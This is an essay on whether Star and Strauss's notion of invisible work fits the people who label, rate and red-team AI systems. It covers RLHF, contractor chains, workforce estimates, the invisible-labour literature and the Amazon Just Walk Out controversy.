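# Invisible labour in AI data work: does Star and Strauss's concept describe the people who rate AI systems?

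## What human raters do for AI systems and who hires them

Data workers are paid to produce, label, judge or check the data that developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. They range from Kenyans who trace outlines on photographs to physicians who comment on a chatbot's answers. Journalists, unions and scholars often call them invisible workers.

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "annotators", "labellers", "raters", "crowdworkers" and several other names for these workers, and treats the terms as largely interchangeable. Some distinctions are still useful. An annotator attaches labels to data, such as the objects in a picture. A rater judges an AI system's output by ranking, scoring or correcting it. A red-teamer tries to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the fault. One person may do all three in a week, so "raters" also serves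 as a name for the whole workforce.

### The tasks

Labelling means attaching a description to a piece of raw data. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency report published in Dawn, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi describes zooming in on crime-scene images and outlining the wounds of dead people. A model that is to write autopsy reports needs thousands of such images. Other labelling is merely odd. In the first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes watching videos and marking the exact millisecond at which a balloon pops.

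When an AI system produces the material, the simplest task for a rater is to choose between two outputs. Business Insider described contractors with software engineering backgrounds who worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through the data-labelling company Snorkel. They compared code from two models and picked the code they preferred, following written guidelines. They did not know which versions of the models they were comparing.

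Other raters write questions, answers and grading criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT and then joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot and wrote an ideal answer to each. They then wrote a rubric, a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. A rubric for a legal brief might give a point for citing the right statute and take one away for citing an invented case. Each task took Katya hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

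Her next project was grading conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. She scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Raters do similar work for search engines. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, mentions workers at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who improved Google's AI-generated search features as well as its Gemini models.

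In red-teaming, raters try to make an AI system produce harmful output to find out where its safety measures fail. The television writer's assignments included coaxing chatbots into giving dangerous instructions and image generators into producing violent scenes.

### From one judgement to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest public account of how a rater's choice affects a finished model. It explains how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Developers have changed the method since then, but the basic outline still applies.

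A labeller sees a prompt, such as a request for a story about a wise frog, and ranks between four and nine answers from the model. Software splits the ranking into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give thirty-six), and each pair records which answer the labeller preferred. The dataset consisted of rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

OpenAI used that dataset to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers labellers preferred tend to get higher numbers. In the last stage, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Engineers call the procedure reinforcement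 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A rater's choice affects the finished chatbot indirectly. It very slightly shifts an estimate of what people prefer, and that estimate is then used to score answers the rater never saw. Answers written by labellers have a more direct effect. Before the reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Evaluation can look the same as training work to the rater, but the developer uses the judgements to measure the model, not to change it. To evaluate InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. OpenAI had asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It also hired a separate group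 who had produced no training data, to check that the model had not simply learned the preferences of the labellers who trained it. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Specialists evaluate AI systems in much the same way, but with higher stakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document it published with the models in September 2026, describes experts who tested how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. One chemist gave it 0, while two others thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Anthropic used these scores in its assessment of the model's risks.

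### The chain of contracts

Developers rarely employ raters directly. The usual chain runs like this:

AI developer → main contractor → subcontractor or platform → worker

The developer orders a certain kind of data from a main contractor. The contractor either recruits workers itself or hands the recruiting, and sometimes the tasks as well, to a smaller firm or an online platform, which then takes on the workers. Instructions and money pass down this chain and finished judgements pass back up, with each party dealing mostly with those directly above or below it. The firms between the developer and the workers are the intermediaries.

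Katya, a worker at the bottom of the hiring chain, found Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles. At Mercor, an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV. Her managers there referred to the developer only as "the client", and she never learnt whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

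One company can own several links in the chain between AI developers and raters. Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, runs both Outlier, which recruits people with specialist knowledge, and Remotasks, which offers small, low-paid tasks. SOMO also reports that Covalen in Dublin does AI training work for Meta, and that Filipino workers label data through Scale AI for Google's self-driving car division.

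The hiring chain can also be short, though Anthropic's seems to have grown longer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training data, reports that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers picked workers themselves on the marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork. By 2024 the company said that several data work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers, and its September 2026 system card still describes a similar arrangement.

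Data workers' formal employment status varies widely. Some Egyptian data workers have jobs with companies or call centres, but *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most work through global platforms such as Appen and Clickworker as independent "work providers". *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) covers 17 outsourcing firms, some of which use African workers remotely and have no office on the continent. A worker may even be contracted as a "customer service representative" but spend much of the day on annotation.

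### Specialists and AI graders

In 2025 and 2026 developers wanted more and more expertise. 凤凰网 plausibly attributes this to the fact that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields.

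Mercor grew by meeting this demand. Three nineteen-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, to grade tasks such as drafting a legal brief or writing a financial memo. Some requests are very specialised, such as AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* listing, which was for a mineral exploration geophysicist to design and review tests for AI models.

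Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) identifies several groups who take such work: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) includes a survey of 914 American annotators, 84 per cent of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. But every respondent worked on Outlier, and Scale AI helped to prepare the survey, so the figure describes only one prosperous part of the industry. Small-task work also continues. In October 2025 Dawn quoted Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, who was earning between 5 and 25 US cents a task.

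AI systems do a growing share of the grading. In a sense they always have, since InstructGPT's reward model was an automatic grader that was trained on human rankings and then scored answers without human help. Rubrics extend this automation because a language model can check an answer against each criterion in a list. A rubric that an expert wrote in a few hours may then be used to produce thousands of automatic grades.

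A review at Anthropic shows how people and machines can split the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company discovered its biological-weapons filters had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback for eleven months. It had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every human message in the 133 million exchanges from that period, more than staff could have read. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, rather than leaving the final judgment on the worrying exchanges to the model.

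The work left to people changes with what machines do badly, a point Yang (2026) makes about data work generally in *An AI job boom?*. At present people write the criteria, attack the models, read the doubtful cases and judge answers in specialist subjects and less common languages. It is hard to say how much of the rest AI already does. Oxford Economics wrote in December 2025 that human annotators held the dominant share of the market. It doubted that automation could match them, partly because the best models scored only about 37 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Oxford Economics also noted that scores on such tests had improved rapidly, so its argument from test scores was bound to become outdated quickly.

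### How many people

Nobody has a census of annotators, which Smart and colleagues attribute to the statistics often being proprietary. Figures range from tens of thousands to millions, mostly because they measure different things.

The usual figure for the number of AI data workers worldwide is "millions", which is only an order of magnitude. The German development agency GIZ (2026) uses it for a workforce that is disproportionately in the Global South and includes transcribers and content moderators, many of whom never rate a chatbot.

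Oxford Economics estimated that there were about 200,000 "earning opportunities" and 9,000 full-time jobs in the United States in 2024. It scaled up data from Scale AI to its own estimate of the whole American market, then corrected for people who work on several platforms. The result therefore depends on a market estimate that ranges from $2.7 billion to $5 billion, and on the assumption that other firms have about as many workers per dollar of revenue as Scale does. A company that hires lawyers and physicians probably has fewer. Most of the 200,000 earning opportunities must be side work rather than ordinary jobs, because the industry's direct contribution to US output was $2.1 billion, or about $10,500 per person before subtracting company profits and the salaries of permanent staff.

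The payroll company Deel gives a much smaller number for the whole world. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the total at more than 70,000 "AI trainers" in over 600 organisations at the end of 2025. The figure comes from Deel's own hiring report and looks far too low for a world total. Anthropic alone gave roughly 50,000 people access to its feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. Part of the gap arises because a count over eleven months includes even people who stayed for two days, whom a year-end count leaves out.

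Adding up the companies' figures would count some people several times. Fuentes works for five platforms, and the Hollywood writer names six companies. The evidence supports only rough estimates that a few hundred thousand Americans earn some income from data work in a year and that, on the broadest definition, millions of people do such work worldwide. Fewer people judge the output of leading chatbots, and no public source gives a precise number.

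All this work leaves many records. A developer orders it, a contractor checks it, and a platform pays for it, though not always for time spent waiting. Economists have estimated its share of national output, and Katya had to install monitoring software before she could begin. Yet the Communications Workers of America, a union, titled its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and even Oxford Economics, using the industry's own data, calls the role of annotated data "largely unseen". It is therefore unclear in what sense, and to whom, the work could be invisible.

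## Star and Strauss's account of invisible work

The best-known attempt to explain how work can be visible to one person and invisible to another is *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), by the American sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss. They asked what counts as work and who sees it. Star had been Strauss's student, and Strauss died in 1996 while they were still writing the paper. They wrote for designers in computer-supported cooperative work, a field concerned with software that groups use to work together. A designer who models an office but overlooks some of what its staff do may build a system that leaves no room for those tasks.

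Star and Strauss drew most of their cases from earlier studies, including a few of Star's own. Their paper therefore offers a way to sort cases but doesn't show how common each kind is.

### Seeing work through indicators

Star and Strauss begin their abstract by stating that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." They say people notice work through "indicators" such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. Observers may disagree about whether a particular indicator is evidence of work.

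Star and Strauss take one example from Mary Kathleen Driscoll's study of a convent. The nuns there scrub floors, print hymnals and iron priests' robes, and they also pray for people who are ill or in trouble. Outsiders request a set number of particular prayers, and there is always a waiting list. An elderly nun confined to bed is ideally placed to shorten the list, as long as her mind is clear. The product of her work is a properly said prayer, and the indicator is a shorter list. An observer who didn't know about the list would think she no longer worked.

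Physical effort is not a reliable sign of work either. The same exertion can be sport, meditation or punishment, and a servant may be paid simply for being available.

Whoever has power over a situation usually decides which signs count, and Star and Strauss's examples of this are much darker. Guards in Nazi concentration camps made prisoners carry a heavy stone block up and down a long quarry staircase repeatedly until they collapsed, then shot them for laziness. The carrying was pointless as labour, but for the guards it produced a death. In Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, the enslaved man Sixo kills and eats a young pig. He denies that this was theft, saying he was improving his owner's property because a fed slave works better, just as a fed field yields more corn. The owner finds the answer clever but beats him anyway, to show who gets to define things.

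The definition of work can also change while the tasks stay much the same, as happened with housework. Before the women's movement of the 1970s, most people saw cleaning and raising children as an act of love or a natural role. The British group Wages for Housework campaigned for the public to treat these tasks as work with economic value. In May 1996, the Canadian census asked about unpaid work for the first time, including bathing children and giving advice to teenagers.

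On this account, anyone who calls work "invisible" must also say to whom. Nardi (1998) wrote in *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the special journal issue that opened with Star and Strauss's paper, that with so fine a division of labour, work is "in a sense, always invisible to everyone but its own practitioners". Taken literally, this makes the label useless because it fits every job. The label is informative only if one names the observer and says what that observer misses.

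### Servants: the work is seen but the person is not

A non-person is a worker whom others ignore socially even though they see the work. Star and Strauss took the term from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied everyday encounters, and applied it to domestic servants in the United States, who were usually women of colour working for white women.

Much of their evidence comes from the sociologist Judith Rollins, who took cleaning jobs herself and interviewed many other Black domestic workers. Her employers saw her sweating and out of breath, but none ever suggested a break, even on an eight-hour day. Another employer wanted to see effort as well as a clean house. She complained about coming home to find the maid sitting with the children, although the cleaning was finished.

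Employers who watched this closely could also behave as if the servant were absent. A mother and son held intimate conversations in front of their maid. One woman turned the heating down when she went out for the day, even though the servant was still in the house. Another household secretly taped a servant's comings and goings and her conversations in her own room. She found out when a six-year-old mentioned that Daddy had switched the tape on. She told her employer that he had violated her civil rights, and never went back.

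Servants sometimes helped make themselves invisible because employers preferred it. Rollins went to one interview well dressed, and the employer hesitated to hire someone who seemed so educated. On her first day she therefore wore a headscarf and old clothes, kept her eyes down and said little beyond "Yes, ma'am". The employer was quite content, although she had already seen Rollins behave normally. Other women parked some distance from the house so their employers would not find out they owned a car.

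Some maids also resisted. One who was tired of doing the laundry stopped rinsing out the soap, so the clothes turned brown and her employer found someone else to wash them. Another spent years writing down her recipes and ideas for table decorations, partly so that her children could read them. When she left the job, her employer asked to borrow the book and never returned it.

The employer knows the cleaner, gives her orders and inspects her work, often in far too much detail, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. But the employer does not see her as a person with skills and a life of her own, and inspecting the cleaning more closely would not change that.

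### Nurses: the person is seen but the work is not

Star and Strauss use the term "background work" for tasks that anyone could see but that people take for granted. Everyone in a hospital sees the nurses, for example, but much of what they do goes unnoticed under the general idea of "care". Parents and secretaries also do a good deal of background work.

*Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, describes how hospitals kept much of nurses' work out of their records. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. Star and Strauss report one interviewee's protest that a nurse is not a bed. When a patient went home, the hospital destroyed the nurses' notes first, because administrators did not require them and doctors thought them irrelevant to research. Nurses also left some of their own work unrecorded. Many resented record-keeping because they felt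 it took time from patients, and few wrote the care plans that hospital accreditation required.

A group at the University of Iowa tried to change this with the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of what nurses do. More than 300 practising nurses and researchers helped to develop it. The original list had some 336 interventions, each with a name, a definition, a set of activities and some background reading. They include delivering painkillers into the epidural space and using humour, which is hard to record as a task with a start and a finish. The eighth edition contains 614 interventions, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing.

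The Iowa team wanted researchers to be able to compare nursing across hospitals and measure its results. It also wanted to protect the profession, since managers cannot easily reward or defend work that their information systems leave out. Bowker and colleagues cite John King's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time" and add that this holds even for people who do not believe the numbers they produce.

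The same list could also be used against nurses. Once a hospital sees nursing as a set of separate tasks, it can give the apparently unskilled ones to someone else. At trial sites, nurses compared using the catalogue and its computer system to arriving in a new foreign country every day, and felt they had gone from experts to novices. The nursing scholar William Cody objected that the project was excluding the theorists who had given nursing its academic standing.

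To avoid the danger of too much visibility, the Iowa team named each intervention but deliberately left its details vague, so that nurses kept some discretion. Star and Strauss use the example of a dying patient to distinguish recording that a nurse sat with the patient from specifying what the nurse should have said. Bowker and colleagues admire the strategy, but they do not show that it raised anyone's pay or saved any jobs. They call the downside of visibility "as yet uncertain".

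### Numbers and distant buyers

Sometimes observers lose sight of both the worker and the work. This can happen when managers who have never watched the job take a measure out of the workplace and use it to distribute money. The work then counts only as far as it affects the measure, which people who have never done the job can manipulate.

Yrjö and Ritva Engeström found a mild version among cleaners in Finnish companies. Good cleaning was judged by visible dirt and by how often cleaners performed each task. These indicators worked badly as people began to worry about bacteria, air quality and allergies, none of which are visible. A cleaner who dealt well with such problems would presumably score no better on the official measure.

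Michael Muller's study of telephone operators, which Nardi summarises, is better evidence because it covers the work before and after a redesign. People who called directory enquiries at the American company US West often asked confused questions, and operators used considerable knowledge to work out what they needed. Managers, however, thought in terms of a standard call, and a partly automated system that designers had built around that call worked poorly. Muller's team studied what the operators did and changed how the machine and the operator divided the conversation. Customers and operators accepted the new version more readily, and each enquiry took less time. Ignoring the operators' skill had been unfair to them and had also cost the company money.

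High status protects workers only partly. American physicians complained that insurers' cost controls kept them from practising medicine properly. Companies prize creative thinking but also want to account for every hour of it. Boland and Schultze mocked this contradiction by imagining a jacket full of sensors that would record a manager's moments of attention and charge them to production. Star and Strauss thought the joke was becoming more realistic as computers became able to track people's presence and emotions.

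Buyers, too, may see neither the worker nor the work, because the product reaches them as a commodity from far away. They then passively help to keep its makers silent. Star and Strauss give this case two sentences and no example, which is a gap because it is probably what many people mean by hidden labour. Star and Strauss also do not explain what a buyer would need to see, or whether seeing it would help the worker.

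### Articulation work and the backstage

However carefully people divide up a job, someone has to fit the pieces together and deal with what nobody planned for. Strauss and his colleagues named this articulation work. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage from a book by Bowker and Star, gives the example of a talk whose host has forgotten to order a projector, so someone hurriedly prints a handout instead. Head nurses, air traffic controllers and parents all do a lot of articulation work. Formal models of a job rarely include it, partly because nobody can list surprises in advance.

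An outsider can easily misread invisible work. A consultant looking for savings, for example, may see secretaries chatting and conclude that they have too little to do. But by chatting, the secretaries share information about their bosses, build up favours that speed unusual requests, and help one another hold off a tiresome client. If the company stops the chatting, the resulting problems may appear only much later and in another department.

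Software often moves this kind of work without reducing it. Some passes to the machine, but just as often another employee has to do it. Star and Strauss expected that in very unequal workplaces the people at the bottom would end up doing it, unless the software's designers had taken those people's work into account.

Another kind of hidden work is preparation for a performance. Goffman distinguished the front stage, where an audience watches, from the backstage, where performers get ready. A concert audience does not hear the hours of practice, and readers of a scientific paper seldom learn about the failed attempts. In these cases the people doing the work hide it themselves, often because others value a flawless result. Star and Strauss warned that an analyst who forces them to reveal it may violate their autonomy or get useless answers about how they work.

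### Good and bad invisibility

Star and Strauss did not want all work to be visible. Some teachers and nurses quietly keep their view of the whole pupil or patient out of bureaucratic categories. Office workers invent shortcuts that nobody else needs to know about. An employee may hide a personal trait at work for good reasons or out of shame. Whether invisibility is good or bad often depends on people's discretion, autonomy and power over their own resources.

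A later British study shows how one worker can have both kinds at once. Maddison, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *They Exist but They Don't Exist*, interviewed 15 disabled workers and 17 personal assistants who supported people like them at work. Part of an assistant's job was to be unobtrusive in front of colleagues, so that everyone would see the disabled person as the one doing the work. Away from colleagues, the assistant and the disabled worker put a good deal of effort into making this possible.

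The assistants were also invisible to the state, and this invisibility served no useful purpose. Official figures did not show how many personal assistants supported people in workplaces, and the researchers had difficulty finding participants. Better statistics would not require assistants to be more conspicuous in the office. More generally, Maddison and colleagues cite evidence that weak regulation and a lack of collective representation leave personal assistants at risk of isolation and exploitation.

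More visibility can therefore help a worker in front of one audience and do harm in front of another. A more detailed description of a job may win recognition for it, but it also gives managers more to monitor, and someone has to fill in the forms. Star and Strauss put four questions to designers of systems that expose people's work to others:

1. When the system makes work visible so that people can coordinate, does everyone benefit from the reduction in articulation work? A publishing system may spare distant scientists from duplicating each other's findings, yet upset technicians' schedules and give secretaries more data to enter.
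2. Can people adapt the system locally and over time? Researchers may want to hold back a finding for a while, or let an old one fade from view.
3. Does the system respect the distance that people already keep from one another? They may need to draw a curtain across parts of their work and open it again later.
4. Do the designers treat visibility as a trade-off when they decide what the system must do?

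These questions are useful for identifying who bears the burden, but less so for deciding whether it is justified, because Star and Strauss offer no rule for weighing an hour saved for a scientist against an hour lost by a secretary.

### From unpaid work to devalued work

The phrase "invisible work" is older than Star and Strauss's paper. In *Invisible Work*, Kaplan Daniels (1987) began with the everyday idea that work is what you have to do to get paid. That idea made much of what women did at home and as volunteers invisible, including organising daily life and keeping institutions going. Kaplan Daniels wanted a wider definition because recognising these activities as work would bring respect to the people who did them.

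Ivan Illich, a social critic, had meanwhile described what he called shadow work. First Things' *Shadow Work* reproduces an example from his book *Gender* that compares two women frying eggs. The grandmother takes her eggs from the chicken coop and cooks them in lard she rendered herself. Her modern descendant buys eggs at the market, drives them home, takes them up in a lift and fries them on a stove. She isn't paid for any of these steps, though each adds value to a commodity.

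Illich (1981), in *Shadow Work*, defined shadow work narrowly as unpaid work that feeds the formal economy. He excluded both subsistence work and underpaid wage labour, and wrote of shadow work that "its unpaid performance is the condition for wages". Star and Strauss quote this passage but then use "shadow work" almost as a synonym for invisible work. This blurs a useful distinction, because their leading example, the domestic servant, is a wage worker. A maid's paid hours are not shadow work in Illich's sense, however low her wage or rude her employer.

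By the late 1990s researchers were studying many kinds of paid work under the same heading. Nardi, who edited the special issue with Yrjö Engeström, counted four kinds of invisible work in it:

- work in places where others do not see it, such as a reference librarian's searches
- work that passes for routine although it takes knowledge and problem-solving, such as a telephone operator's
- work by people whom others ignore, such as domestic servants
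- informal activity that appears in no job description, such as gossip and storytelling, but that holds a workplace together

Nardi gives an example of the consequences for librarians. In 1997 the head of Apple's library showed it to a senior executive in a last attempt to save it from budget cuts. The executive asked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" and the library closed. She blames the closure only partly on the invisibility of the librarians' work. That seems right, because a company short of money may close even a library whose work it understands.

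*Invisible Labor* (2016), edited by Crain, Cherry and Poster, widened the subject further. Its essays discuss, among others, shop workers who act as walking advertisements and take some of their pay in clothing discounts. The editors' definition, as Maddison and colleagues report it, covers activities that workers must perform to get or keep a job but that employers and others overlook, ignore or devalue. A shop assistant may be in full view of customers even though nobody counts the effort of looking right as work.

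The term had come to cover so much that Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, found little agreement on what it meant. Hatton proposed three overlapping causes of invisibility. Cultural mechanisms make a skill look natural, as when employers expect women to be caring and therefore see no expertise in care. Spatial mechanisms hide work done in places that people do not think of as workplaces, such as homes and prisons. Legal mechanisms leave work outside the definition of employment because it is unpaid, illegal or off the books. Each obscures the fact that someone is working, which helps lower the work's economic value.

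Adams (2022) argues in *Invisible labour* that the law helps to determine which human labour counts as work, and that this shapes how the law regulates that work. A worker may be visible to an employer and still fall outside the category that a court recognises.

Hatton's definition is tidier than Star and Strauss's and better explains why some jobs pay badly. But because it requires that the work be economically devalued, it fits poorly with a well-paid executive whose thinking can't be recorded on a timesheet, or a nurse who prefers to keep some conversations off the record. Star and Strauss's concept covers both, though it is so broad that it needs to be applied carefully.

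On either account, invisible work is more than work that nobody counts or pays for. A maid earns wages, and her employer watches her closely. A bedridden nun's prayers are hardly wage labour, yet the convent values them and can see the waiting list shrink.

### Five questions for any job

Neither Star and Strauss nor their successors supply a test for invisible work, but their cases suggest one. It consists of five questions to ask separately about each observer who matters:

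1. Does this observer see the worker as a person, or only the product?
2. Does the observer recognise the skill, or take it for a routine task or a natural talent?
3. Which indicators stand for the work, and who sets them?
4. Does the pay cover all the time that the work takes?
5. Does the worker have any control over what the observer sees?

A job can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The employers Rollins described saw the cleaning and set the indicators, but they did not recognise the person. The maids had little control over what employers saw, beyond parking the car around the corner. The Iowa nurses gained an indicator of their own and kept some control over its detail. The fourth question has to stay separate because an employer can pay for every minute and still see no skill in the work, or admire the skill and leave an hour of preparation unpaid.

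Scholars and critics disagree about whether people who rate AI systems do invisible work in Star and Strauss's sense. Some see a clear case of it, while others think that calling the work invisible misidentifies the problem.

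## The case that raters do invisible work

People who see a clear case of invisible work in AI usually start with the customer, who asks an app for something and gets it, apparently from the software alone. In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), Professor Mark Graham compares this with ordinary shopping. People who drink coffee or buy shoes probably have some notion of a plantation or a sweatshop, but very few can picture the workers behind an AI product, because companies present it as automated. Graham calls the companies complicit.

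### People behind a software call

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) is the best-known version of the argument. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying people in the United States and India who did online tasks on demand. They drew on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. Their term "ghost work" covers content moderation and customer service as well as labelling data for AI.

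Workers are hidden behind an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of instructions that one program can send to another. Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk extended the idea to requests for human work. A programmer writes a few lines of code that post a task and a price, a worker accepts it, and the answer comes back as data. The code can also check the answer and pay for it, so to the programmer, asking a person looks much like asking a computer.

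Gray and Suri illustrate this with an imagined Uber ride in Chicago. The driver, Sam, has shaved off his beard, so his selfie from that morning no longer matches his photograph on file, and Uber's software flags his account. Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad, compares the two pictures and confirms that they show the same man. Sam then picks up his passenger, and neither of them learns that Ayesha exists. Gray and Suri based the scene on what they knew of such workers and never watched anyone do the task, but they report that similar checks decided about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

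Programmers who use raters' judgments may know as little about the work behind them as the people who use the finished system. Kala, a trained electrical engineer in Bangalore, judged whether phrases were obscene for a platform that Microsoft used internally. When she was unsure, her two teenage sons helped her decide, but Microsoft presumably received only her click.

Gray and Suri argue that such work keeps coming back as software improves, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". Software handles most of a job and people handle the rest. Their answers help train the software, which then takes over more of the job. But by then engineers and customers want something harder, which again needs people. Social media companies, for instance, needed large numbers of moderators only after their platforms outgrew what automatic filters could manage. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020)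 studied what they call micro-work. They found people preparing data for AI, verifying its output and sometimes impersonating it, and similarly concluded that AI production would still need them after the technology matured.

The shift from labelling pictures to writing rubrics and judging specialist answers fits this prediction well. One of Gray and Suri's interviewees, a stay-at-home father named Justin, labelled pictures of "camelback" couches after looking up the word. Developers now pay lawyers to grade legal briefs, but few would pay a lawyer's rate for labelling couches. The pattern doesn't show that each new round of tasks will employ as many people as the last, or the same people.

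Gray and Suri call on-demand work ghost work when its legal status is unsettled and the people who benefit from it cannot see who is doing it. They do not object to the tasks themselves. Many of their interviewees valued choosing their own hours and avoiding a long commute, and some had few other ways to earn money because of a disability or where they lived.

### What technology firms gain

In *The cultural work of microwork*, Irani (2015) asked what hiding the workers does for the people who hire them. Irani had spent four years observing the industry and helped to run a website for Mechanical Turk workers. On Mechanical Turk, clients, called "requesters," saw each worker as a string of letters and numbers, along with the worker's answer and the time it took. They could refuse to pay without giving a reason.

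Through Mechanical Turk, the founders of a small start-up could use 60,000 people and do much of the hiring, sorting and dismissing in code and spreadsheets. They could go on thinking of themselves as inventors, when they would ordinarily look like managers of a huge workforce. Irani argues that the system therefore produces a difference in status as well as finished tasks, because some people become creators while others become part of the computer. Citing Star and Strauss, Irani adds that supposedly menial workers are in practice creative too.

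When a program for sorting email broke down at the blogger Stig Hammond's company, he gave the job to Wamique, a fast-rising member of the support staff. Hammond felt bad about assigning such mindless work, and colleagues began calling Wamique the "Human API". Mechanical Turk relieved this discomfort by letting companies send such tasks to strangers instead of someone in the office.

Hiding labour can also raise a company's valuation. At an industry panel that Irani attended, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up wondered aloud whether it was a labour business or a software business. A venture capitalist who had invested "hoping it was a technology company and not a labor company" replied that software companies got higher valuations. Investors have reason to prefer them, because a program can often serve another million customers at little extra cost, whereas a firm that relies on people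 has to pay for more of their time.

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, gives both incentives that critics usually cite for hiding these workers: customers see technological "magic", and investors see a business that can grow cheaply. Sarkar compares AI with the automat, a type of American restaurant where customers took meals from a wall of coin-operated machines while cooks and dishwashers worked behind it. According to a BI Norwegian Business School summary of Gemma Newlands's research, hiding people also helps sellers avoid awkward questions about privacy. Owners of home assistants, for example, might object if they knew that contractors listened to some of their recordings.

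### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take goods and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and other sensors track what each person picks up, and the customer gets a receipt afterwards. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that over a thousand Amazon workers in India had been supporting the system in mid-2022. Their work included labelling footage to train it and checking some of the purchases. The report got little attention. That September, an Amazon executive compared the technology to "magic" in a press release.

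The story spread widely only in April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its American grocery shops. By then it had changed, and in the popular version workers in India watched shoppers live and did by hand what the cameras were supposed to do.

Amazon called this untrue. In a blog post, it said its "associates" labelled real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the system and did not watch live video to produce receipts. It added that human reviewers were common in any AI system where accuracy mattered.

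Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president and one of the system's inventors, went further in a Fortune interview published on the same day as the post (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*). He said that besides labelling video for training, staff checked a small proportion of shopping trips before the receipts went out, mainly those where the software was unsure who had taken what. They also examined cases that had only just passed the confidence threshold, to find out what had nearly gone wrong.

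Scientific American reports that an anonymous source told The Information that as many as 700 of every 1,000 transactions needed human review. Kumar thought that sounded high and denied that the figure applied to receipts. But he confirmed that staff had tagged "a significant portion" of early transactions in the large shops afterwards to train the algorithms. Amazon would not disclose the actual share.

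Amazon's account is believable and rules out the crudest version of the story, in which people merely pretended to be a machine. But Amazon also largely concedes Gray and Suri's point, because a shop without cashiers still depended on people to teach the software and settle doubtful cases, and the shopper saw only a receipt. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can say how much human work went into each receipt.

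Secrecy explains only part of the public's ignorance, though. Del Rey had reported on people behind the scenes before the first Amazon Go shop opened to the public, and The Information's article was almost a year old when it went viral. The facts were available, but few people looked for them until the product seemed to have failed.

### Intention or indifference

Miceli and Dinika go further in *Data Workers' Inquiry*, saying that companies have made this labour "invisible by design". The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, that AI companies purposely hide data workers. "By design" could mean that companies set out to hide workers, or only that they built a system in which nobody sees them. The evidence for the second reading is much better.

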